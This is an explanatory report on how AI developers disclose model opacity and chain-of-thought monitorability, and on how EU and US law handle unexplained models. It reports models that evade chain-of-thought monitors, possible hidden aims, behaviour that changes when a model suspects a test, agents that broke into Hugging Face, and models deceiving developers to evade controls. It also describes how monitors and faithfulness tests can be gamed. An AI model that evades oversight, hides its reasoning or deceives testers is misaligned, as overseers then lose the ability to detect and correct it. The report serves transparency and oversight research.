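In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of how training had changed between GPT-5 and Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the main finding was that recent models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down the steps, partly because they are more capable and partly because of their architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation.

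Readers of the September card might have thought OpenAI had ruled out this role for architecture. The two documents don't necessarily conflict, because in September OpenAI had ruled it out only as the reason for Astra's greater control over its notes. But customers who wanted to know whether the design had made the model harder to monitor had to wait about two months for an answer.

Cost is especially relevant to disclosure because developers can choose whether to pay for more reasoning that people can check. OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one with a short chain. Suppose the small model writes 10,000 tokens at 1 unit each and the large one writes 2,000 at 4 units each. The small model costs 10,000 units and the large one 8,000, so for 25 per cent more the developer gets the same answer and five times as much reasoning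 to check. A company that serves millions of requests has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper option, and its customers cannot know that it did unless it tells them.

Reassuringly, in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI therefore treats this control as an indirect sign of risk, not as evidence of deceit. The company, which was studying its own models, concluded that developers will need to check models' actions, results and internals as well as their written reasoning.

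OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to Exame, the new model's system card also reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that a monitor missed more violations when given the full written reasoning along with the actions than when given the actions alone.

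### What a customer could learn from the official documents

A bank choosing a payments agent in the first week of September would have learned from OpenAI's documents alone that Astra's reasoning was a poorer guide to its actions than Sol's, roughly how much poorer, and that the main reason was that Astra wrote less. The bank could have responded by keeping complete records of the agent's actions and perhaps by paying for longer reasoning. Pachocki's essay, which has a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand", is closer to a general notice that nobody understands the model, and such a notice would have applied to Sol as well.

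The Information's report probably did not prompt this disclosure. OpenAI's extensive testing of Astra must have taken longer than two days, and the company had promised a system card on the day the report appeared. The leak did prompt Pachocki to give the only public figure for Astra's depth, in a social media post that the bank could easily have missed.

The bank could not have learned whether Astra was looped from the card's section on training, because that section covers the training data and the use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) but does not mention the architecture. The later passage on "any architectural changes" does not make clear whether there were any. The bank would also have had to take OpenAI's word for how much Astra can do with reasoning switched off, because the company had no plans to offer customers that setting.

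Redwood Research proposed standard reports on such changes soon afterwards, on 10 September, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) later proposed them too. OpenAI promised in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was, although it planned to share more in the following months. Without knowing the limit, a reader who saw monitorability fall again in a later card could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

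## What should a disclosure say, and who could check it?

A better disclosure would have filled the gaps in GPT-6 Astra's system card and given someone outside OpenAI a way to check the figures.

Four proposals cover parts of this. Redwood Research published one a week after Astra's release. Another is *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The July version, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked for outside access to chains of thought and four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. The November update makes access a fifth indicator and expands it to include details of the architecture. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommended industry norms in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026).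 Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from a model's internals.

| Item | Redwood Research | Davies and Bearman | Frontier Model Forum | Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Publish opaque serial depth, confirmed by outsiders | Show relevant details to qualified outsiders | Prefer designs that need written reasoning | No request |
| Written reasoning | Publish evidence on monitorability | Publish four kinds of score | Publish test results in model cards | No request |
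| Raw chains of thought | Give outside experts unredacted test results | Give qualified outsiders access | No public release recommended | No request |
| Internals | No request | No request | No request | Let outsiders reproduce three kinds of evidence |
| Company policy | Publish it | Optional extra | No request | No request |
| Timing | About every six months | Every quarter or every release | With the model card | Before release |

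None of the four asks for a general statement that nobody understands the model.

### The design and the company's policy

Redwood wants each company to report roughly how opaque serial depth varies across its near-frontier models, including prototypes that only its own researchers use. Because agents can also pass activations to one another, companies would ideally describe how their agents communicate and whether those agents store shared memories as activations.

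Each company would also publish a policy on designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. In it, the company would explain how it identifies such designs, what test results would convince it that a design had not made a model harder to monitor, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. OpenAI promised with Astra to accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", and a policy like this would have included the limit. The policy would take almost no effort to write, though a company could make it too vague to be useful.

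Architecture is the most commercially sensitive item in these proposals. The depth figure alone reveals little, because a looped model and an ordinary model with more layers can have the same depth. But Redwood also asks roughly what share of a company's research computing and staff is working on designs that could hide reasoning, and the answer would show rivals where the company expects to make gains. Redwood also includes prototypes, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage, but rivals would then hear of the idea sooner, and some might copy it.

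Davies and Bearman would avoid much of this by showing the details only to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. They chose their indicators by scoring 21 candidates on qualities such as how informative each was and how easily an outsider could verify it. Architecture scored lower than access to raw chains of thought, but they included both because a model might write a long chain of thought and still do important reasoning elsewhere. They defined only the top and bottom of the scoring scale, so the rankings depend heavily on their judgement.

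### Whether the written reasoning is readable and true

Naturalness measures whether people can follow the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman propose that a language model, calibrated against human ratings, score samples from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and that the developer publish the average for each type of task. One sign that this measure is needed is that OpenAI, in a report on misbehaving agents, printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

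An average score can hide the passages that matter most. If 95 per cent of chains score 4 and the rest score 0, the average is 3.8, which sounds excellent, but a monitor cannot read one chain in twenty. Developers could also publish the share of low scores without further testing. Even readable reasoning can be hard to monitor. Google DeepMind called the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative, but said that monitoring the model was "more challenging compared to past models".

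A developer could raise its naturalness score by training the chain of thought to look tidy. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid such training where they can. It also declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because public scrutiny would pressure developers to "sanitize" them. Publishing a naturalness score could create the same pressure, so the developer should also state whether it trained the chain of thought directly.

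A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the answer. A model may instead produce an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Writing may also help the model calculate even if the words don't describe the calculation, or the choice of words may carry a message that an ordinary reader would not notice.

Each of these failures requires its own test. For the first, testers add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If hints change 80 out of 200 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 80 cases, the score is 25 per cent. For the second, they alter part of the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relied on what it wrote. For the third, they reword the reasoning, and in this test a worse answer is a bad sign.

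A large drop is therefore reassuring in the second test and worrying in the third, so a single combined score could mislead. Davies and Bearman ask for the whole set before and after the later rounds of training, to show whether that training did damage. The tests reveal few trade secrets, but they take more computation than rating readability because the model has to answer the same questions many times. A model could also game them by learning to acknowledge only the kinds of hint that testers usually plant. No leading developer reports the full set.

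### Controllability scores

In March 2026, OpenAI began publishing controllability scores, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores measure how often a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3 per cent of the time in chains of 10,000 characters. The accompanying study found scores from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted the mistake and then used it four more times.

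GPT-5.4's score of 0.3 per cent is not comparable with the 60.9 per cent that OpenAI later reported for Astra, because scores fall as the reasoning gets longer and OpenAI measured Astra's on much shorter chains of reasoning. A low score doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to monitor.

Anthropic and Google now report on this as well. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 4 Argon no more capable of it than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal lengths of reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish such scores alongside the five indicators. A customer could follow one company's score from release to release, but could not safely compare the three companies, because their tests differ.

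### Whether a monitor catches harm

Developers should publish the share of harmful actions that get past the monitor in a standard set of scenarios, along with the monitor's false-alarm rate. Davies and Bearman also ask developers to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use in practice.

Detection scores leave out how much of a model's activity the monitor reads, which can matter more than its accuracy. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the violations it reads, but reads only a tenth of conversations, catches 9 per cent overall. OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. An excellent detection score published a week earlier would have been accurate but no help, because the monitor was not running.

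Uplift is how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions. Suppose a monitor scores 0.55 on an old model from its actions alone and 0.80 when it also reads the chain of thought. For a new model, the scores are 0.65 and 0.75, so uplift has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10. Part of that fall is an improvement, because the new model's actions are easier to judge, but its reasoning also helps the monitor less. Davies and Bearman therefore ask for separate results for actions alone, reasoning alone and both together.

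Redwood goes further and asks for stress tests, in which experts try increasingly hard to get the model past its monitor. They would also study real misbehaviour from everyday use and look for important steps that the model never wrote down. These tests are probably the hardest to game, because outside experts would run their own experiments. They are also expensive, and the full results would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitor. Redwood would give the experts everything and the public their findings without trade secrets. The public version should also leave out details that would help someone evade the monitor.

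### How much developers publish now

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, rating each company on five indicators. All three got full marks for uplift, and the other 12 ratings were "partial". A partial rating typically meant that the company had tested only one area, had published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or had given a summary instead of the raw data.

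The auditors conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, since each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. Their own ratings support a weaker conclusion, because four of the five indicators have not been fully reported by any developer. What full reporting would require is therefore still partly a guess, though the audit shows that no company would be starting from nothing.

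A developer can also publish a statement about an item without informing anyone. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, scores developers item by item. In its December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company 0 on explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had published a sentence on the subject for o3 and o4-mini, saying that the data included public information and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. That could describe almost any leading model. It would have satisfied a rule that required only "a statement on training data", and developers would probably write similar sentences to satisfy a rule that required "a statement on interpretability".

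### Evidence from the internals

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which an outside checker reproduces a developer's evidence about a model's internals. The developer starts with a claim that someone can test, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make a biological weapon. It then supplies three kinds of evidence besides the refusal rate:

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a request is one the model should refuse
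- an activation-patching experiment that finds the parts of the network on which refusal depends
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training and was not there before

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The probe, for example, would have to rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95 per cent of the time. Even so, a probe that just met this minimum would catch only about half of the positive cases when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of the negative ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The checker would work within a fixed limit on computing time, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the result whether or not the evidence held up.

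The three kinds of evidence make the trial harder to game, because a developer that trained its model to satisfy the probe would still have to pass the patching test. But the trial would be of limited use for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are practical in a secure setting for models of 7 to 70 billion weights, but full patching is not yet practical for models above about 400 billion. The before-and-after comparison also requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which a developer may not want to share. A detailed map of the parts that produce refusals could help someone disable them, so it should not be made public.

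The trial does not match the reason for it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that people need to look inside models to check for hidden aims, yet their example is a refusal, which testers can observe from outside. The trial covers only claims with a testable condition, and "this model has no hidden aim" is hard to put in testable form. The trial would give checkers useful practice, but it would not yet tell the bank whether its payments agent was waiting to act on a hidden aim when no one was watching.

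### Checking a claim without seeing the design

An outside checker can test a model with independent methods, or can review how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls the second approach confirmation. It is generally cheaper and may need less access to the model, but it will not uncover problems that the developer's tests were not designed to find.

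Redwood thinks outsiders could confirm a depth figure without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who could report a false figure in confidence. How well this works depends on how safe employees feel. Suppose 40 engineers know that their company has published a false figure, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling the checker. The chance that all 40 stay silent is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If fear of dismissal reduces each engineer's chance of speaking to 1 per cent, the chance that all 40 stay silent rises to about 67 per cent. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI may therefore have made this kind of check less reliable by dismissing Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

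Hardware can protect both a developer's model and an evaluator's test questions. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave, a part of a computer sealed off from the rest of the machine. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. Google and AVERI first approved the program that would run. The hardware then proved that it was running only that program, and the weights and test questions entered the enclave encrypted. Only AVERI could decrypt and mark the answers. This prevented Google from training its model on the questions and AVERI from copying the model.

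AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. The method also doesn't show whether customers are using the model that AVERI tested. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if the weights change, but customers who use a model over the internet can't check its weights against the fingerprint.

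Raw chains of thought are harder to protect, because a checker has to read them. Rivals could train their own models on leaked chains, and the chains sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Developers have still shared them under agreed terms. METR received them from the companies that took part in its pilot risk assessment earlier in 2026, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for a specific purpose.

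### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with four organisations. Since GPT-4, outside groups had been testing OpenAI's models before release, but these assessors would work inside the company. Depending on the task, they could see training data, source code, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

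A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI, whether they do so under strong tests or in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, will use its tools to study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

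Outside assessors differ in what they are allowed to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw chains of thought. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and can ask to remove trade secrets and other non-public information from the report. Transluce cannot publish anything about the internal-only models, but the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers and a released one did not, the public would hear only about the released one. Redwood's proposal is right to cover internal models, because new designs appear there first.

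Under the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Transluce will likewise list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. These provisions are valuable because they help readers tell whether an evaluator found no problems or was prevented from looking.

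NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

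Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. The three dismissed researchers argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI arranged the assessments without being forced to, but notes that none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The announced tasks also don't include confirming what Pachocki said about Astra's depth.

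A company can influence a report without removing anything from it. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI commented on the report as well as requesting redactions, and METR (2026) changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR was open about this, and some of the changes were corrections that any careful investigator would welcome. The principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow also include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but customers already using the model remain at risk in the meantime, so somebody other than the developer should be able to set the deadline.

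### A sample disclosure

Apollo Research's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to word a safety claim. *Scheming research* reports that Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". Tests can support a comparison like this, but they would not have supported a statement that Sol does not scheme.

The following disclosure applies the same restraint to an invented payments agent called Harbour 2.

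**Nobody, including its developer, can fully explain how Harbour 2 reaches its decisions.** The developer has tested what the system does and knows how it was trained.

| Claim | Evidence | What is not understood |
|---|---|---|
| In tasks like those tested, it makes an unauthorised payment less than once in 1,000 tasks. | No failures in 3,000 tasks drawn at random from a customer trial. An outside evaluator re-marked 300 of them. | Why it chooses one action over another, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. |
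| People can usually read its reasoning. | Average of 3.7 out of 4, with 2 per cent of chains scoring below 2. The developer did not train the reasoning to look tidy. | Whether the written reasons are the real ones. When a planted hint changed its answer, it said so 40 per cent of the time. |
| The monitor catches most known kinds of violation. | It caught 82 per cent of staged violations and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of innocent tasks. From actions alone it caught 70 per cent. It reads every payment task. | How many violations of a new kind it would miss. |
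| It has no more room for hidden reasoning than Harbour 1. | Opaque serial depth of 5,160 for both models. The evaluator confirmed this in interviews with 12 engineers and did not see the design. | What the model works out in its activations before it writes each word. |
| **The developer does not claim that it has no hidden aim.** | A probe and a six-week outside audit found none. The evaluator asked for the training data and the developer refused. | Whether either method would have found one. |

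**Limit:** the developer will withdraw Harbour 2 from payments if the monitor's catch rate falls below 75 per cent.

A bank could act on every row. It could keep its own spending limits because of the first and third rows, and it could ask the evaluator how much the missing training data mattered. None of the rows would let a rival copy the model. The developer would already have most of the figures if it tested its model properly, so the main extra expense would be the evaluator's time.

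A developer would most want to leave out the last row, because a competitor that had examined its model less carefully could write "no hidden aims found" and look safer to a hurried buyer. The difference in care would be easier to see if every developer had to answer the question in the same form and name the checks that an outsider had asked for and not received. A developer could also game the figures in the other rows by choosing easy payment tasks or staging violations that its monitor was sure to notice. The evaluator should therefore select the tasks, design some of the violations, and keep both secret until the tests are over.

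## What does the law already require?

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to document their models, but none requires them to tell the public that nobody can fully explain a model. The developer of Harbour 2 could therefore have lawfully left out the first line of its disclosure. Older laws restrict opaque models the most, because they entitle people to reasons when a computer helps to refuse them something.

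### Documents for the authorities in Europe

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

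*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires a model's developer to write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer must give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, on request. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that the developer must also prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their own products.

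The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include "the architecture and number of parameters". A developer of a looped model would therefore have to describe its architecture, but the annex does not specify how much detail is enough, so a lenient official might accept "a transformer". The annex also covers the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its different parameters "as applicable".

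Read literally, that last item would require developers to explain what their models' billions of weights do, which no developer can. In practice, they will probably describe a few design settings. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* opens by requiring only what is "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives developers more discretion over what to disclose. No item requires them to report what they tried and failed to explain.

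Companies that build on a model also learn its architecture, because the European Commission's *Annex 12* includes it in the information they must receive. A European bank that built its own payments agent on a looped model could therefore be entitled to know about the model's architecture, even though the bank's customers could not find out. Officials who obtain the documentation must keep it confidential, including any trade secrets, under the seventh paragraph of *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

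The main document Article 53 requires a developer to publish is a summary of its training content. A separate article, which has applied since August 2026, entitles people who chat with an AI system to know that it is one. Neither rule concerns whether anyone understands the model.

Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that under the EU AI Act, developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation if they publish the weights and information on the architecture and use, unless the model poses "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risks must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The open-source exemption lets developers publish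 weights in place of documentation, although having the weights doesn't enable anyone to explain the model.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

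The code's transparency chapter provides a form for the technical documentation, including a general description of the architecture. It encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the completed form but does not require them to. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report covering the risks it assessed, its reasons for going ahead and, in broad terms, the model's architecture. The signatory publishes a summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercial secrets first.

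The chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one of several emerging safety measures a developer might use, but it does not require developers to keep that reasoning readable. A signatory whose new model had become harder to monitor would probably have to tell the AI Office, because the change affects how well its safeguards work. The public might read only a sentence about it.

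### State laws in America

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish more. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. With each new model, they must publish a report covering its intended uses, restrictions on its use, assessments of its risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets from these documents, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without giving the secrets away.

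The law does not mention architecture or internals. A developer would have to include a loss of monitorability in its published report only if its assessment of catastrophic risk depended on monitorability. The bank's credit model would be far too small for the law to cover, even if nobody could explain why it refused people credit.

SB 53's rules on incidents come closest to this question. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, if a model deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count. Large developers also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public gets only anonymised yearly totals of incidents, starting in 2027.

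A company can meet such requirements without revealing much about how it makes decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". The existence of two documents does not show that they conflict, since a legal filing may be narrower, but someone who reads only the filing could miss commitments or doubts that appear only in the safety policy.

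New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, do not start until 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The act does not require developers to disclose that a model is not understood. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the most capable models, but whether it differs from the other two depends on its final wording and start date, which can't be inferred from them.

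| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Published | Given to authorities or builders | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Summary of training content | Technical documentation | Yes, not published |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Summaries of safety reports, where necessary | Full safety reports | Yes, in general terms |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework and a report with each model | Incidents and risks from internal use | No |
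| New York RAISE Act | Main duties start in January 2027 | Much as in California | Incidents | No |

Seth and Sankarapu argue that such laws accept evidence too weak to support the claims based on it. That problem is separate from who gets to read the evidence, because even a regulator with full access could be looking at weak evidence. Publishing it would at least let others notice the weakness.

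### When silence is lawful and a false claim is not

American law is stricter with developers that falsely claim to understand their models than with those that say nothing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids companies from deceiving consumers about facts that would affect their choices. A developer would risk breaking that act by advertising "we know why our model makes every decision," but probably not by publishing only its test scores.

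This gives lawyers a reason to advise against any statement on the subject, even an honest one that might contain an error. If the law required an answer to a fixed question, silence would no longer be an option, and the existing rules on false statements would apply to the answer.

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about the material factors that make its shares risky. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026, which makes this duty more important. If a developer could lose important customers or face large lawsuits because it cannot explain its models, it may well have to disclose that inability in a public filing. But the test is whether investors could lose money, so a flaw that harmed a few hundred loan applicants might be too small to require disclosure.

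### European rules for banks and other deployers

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. Article 13 requires the supplier of such a system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must also describe the system's accuracy and limitations, and any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. This includes enabling them to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its results, reject them and stop the system.

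None of this requires understanding the model's internal mechanisms. A loan officer who knows nothing about the model's neurons might still know that it is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and overrule it in those cases. But a supplier would struggle to comply if nobody could sensibly interpret its model's output, even if the model did well in tests.

These two articles do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Credit scoring systems are in the earlier group.

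Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or basic rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems and was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. A bank facing a request in December 2026 could argue that it did not yet have a high-risk system in the legal sense, and a court might agree.

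A refused applicant has a safer claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are made solely by automated means and have a legal or similarly serious effect. The requirement that decisions be solely automated could have excluded many credit scores, because the company that calculates a score often leaves the decision to a lender. But the EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

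### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The same court explained on 27 February 2025 what "meaningful information" means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and an Austrian court found that it had told her too little.

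The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that a company might show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

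Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this objection must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's interest against the company's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The Austrian applicant could therefore have the material reviewed, but this would not have helped if the company itself did not know why its system rated her badly.

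The ruling concerns the person who asks and does not require anyone else to be told what she learns. The duty begins when a deployer uses a model to make decisions about people, sometimes years after the developer released it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that she did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

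The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons for refusing credit, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. It also describes a way to find those reasons, in which the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and those people averaged 35 points for payment history, 30 for income and 15 for time at their address. An applicant with 10, 25 and 15 scores 50. Her shortfalls of 25, 5 and 0 add up to the missing 30 points, so payment history is the main reason.

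This works because the score is a sum, whereas a neural network can combine facts in other ways. Let a be 1 if an applicant has recently moved and b be 1 if she has recently changed jobs, with both 0 otherwise. Consider two invented models with the same pass mark of 80:

score A = 100 − 40 × a × b

score B = 100 − 40 × max(a, b)

An applicant who has done both scores 60 on either model. On model A, removing either fact raises her score to 100, so each appears to account for all 40 lost points, and the two effects add up to 80. On model B, removing only one fact leaves her score at 60 because the other is enough to keep it there, so a bank that changed one fact at a time would find no reason for the refusal.

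Someone who can see these formulas can easily explain either refusal. A bank with an opaque model would have to find the pattern by experiment. If the model used 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer could try all 1,048,576 combinations, and the bank could give accurate reasons without examining the model's weights. But if the input to a language model is a letter from the applicant and a year of bank statements, the bank has no short list of facts to vary. Changing one sentence might also change what the model infers from the next.

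### How a duty to give reasons restricts an opaque model

If the bank can't find the true reasons for a refusal, it cannot lawfully send the refusal anyway and use the model's complexity as an excuse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, took this position in a 2022 circular. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give the true reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circular.

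The bank then has several lawful options. It could replace the model with a simpler one, which might be nearly as accurate, judging by the studies Buijsman cites. It could design the network so that each factor contributes separately to the score. Or it could let the opaque model approve applications and send every other case to a loan officer, who would make her own decision and record her reasons. In each case the law prevents an unexplained model from refusing people, but it doesn't require the bank to tell the public that it had one.

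This helps a refused applicant more than a general notice would, because it gives her something she can dispute, such as a claim that she missed a payment she actually made. It also leaves the bank to deal with the problems caused by an opaque model.

The duty to give reasons protects applicants only to the extent that the reasons are accurate. A bank could run a second program that produces plausible explanations, and few applicants could tell whether they were accurate. Models that accept applicants on bad terms, set insurance reserves or plan hospital staffing may never trigger the duty. A bank can also meet it even if neither the bank nor the developer knows how the model would behave in a recession.

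### What the White House accord adds

As of December 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI transparency. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government met the leading developers in August about a framework for such models and kept the framework private. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

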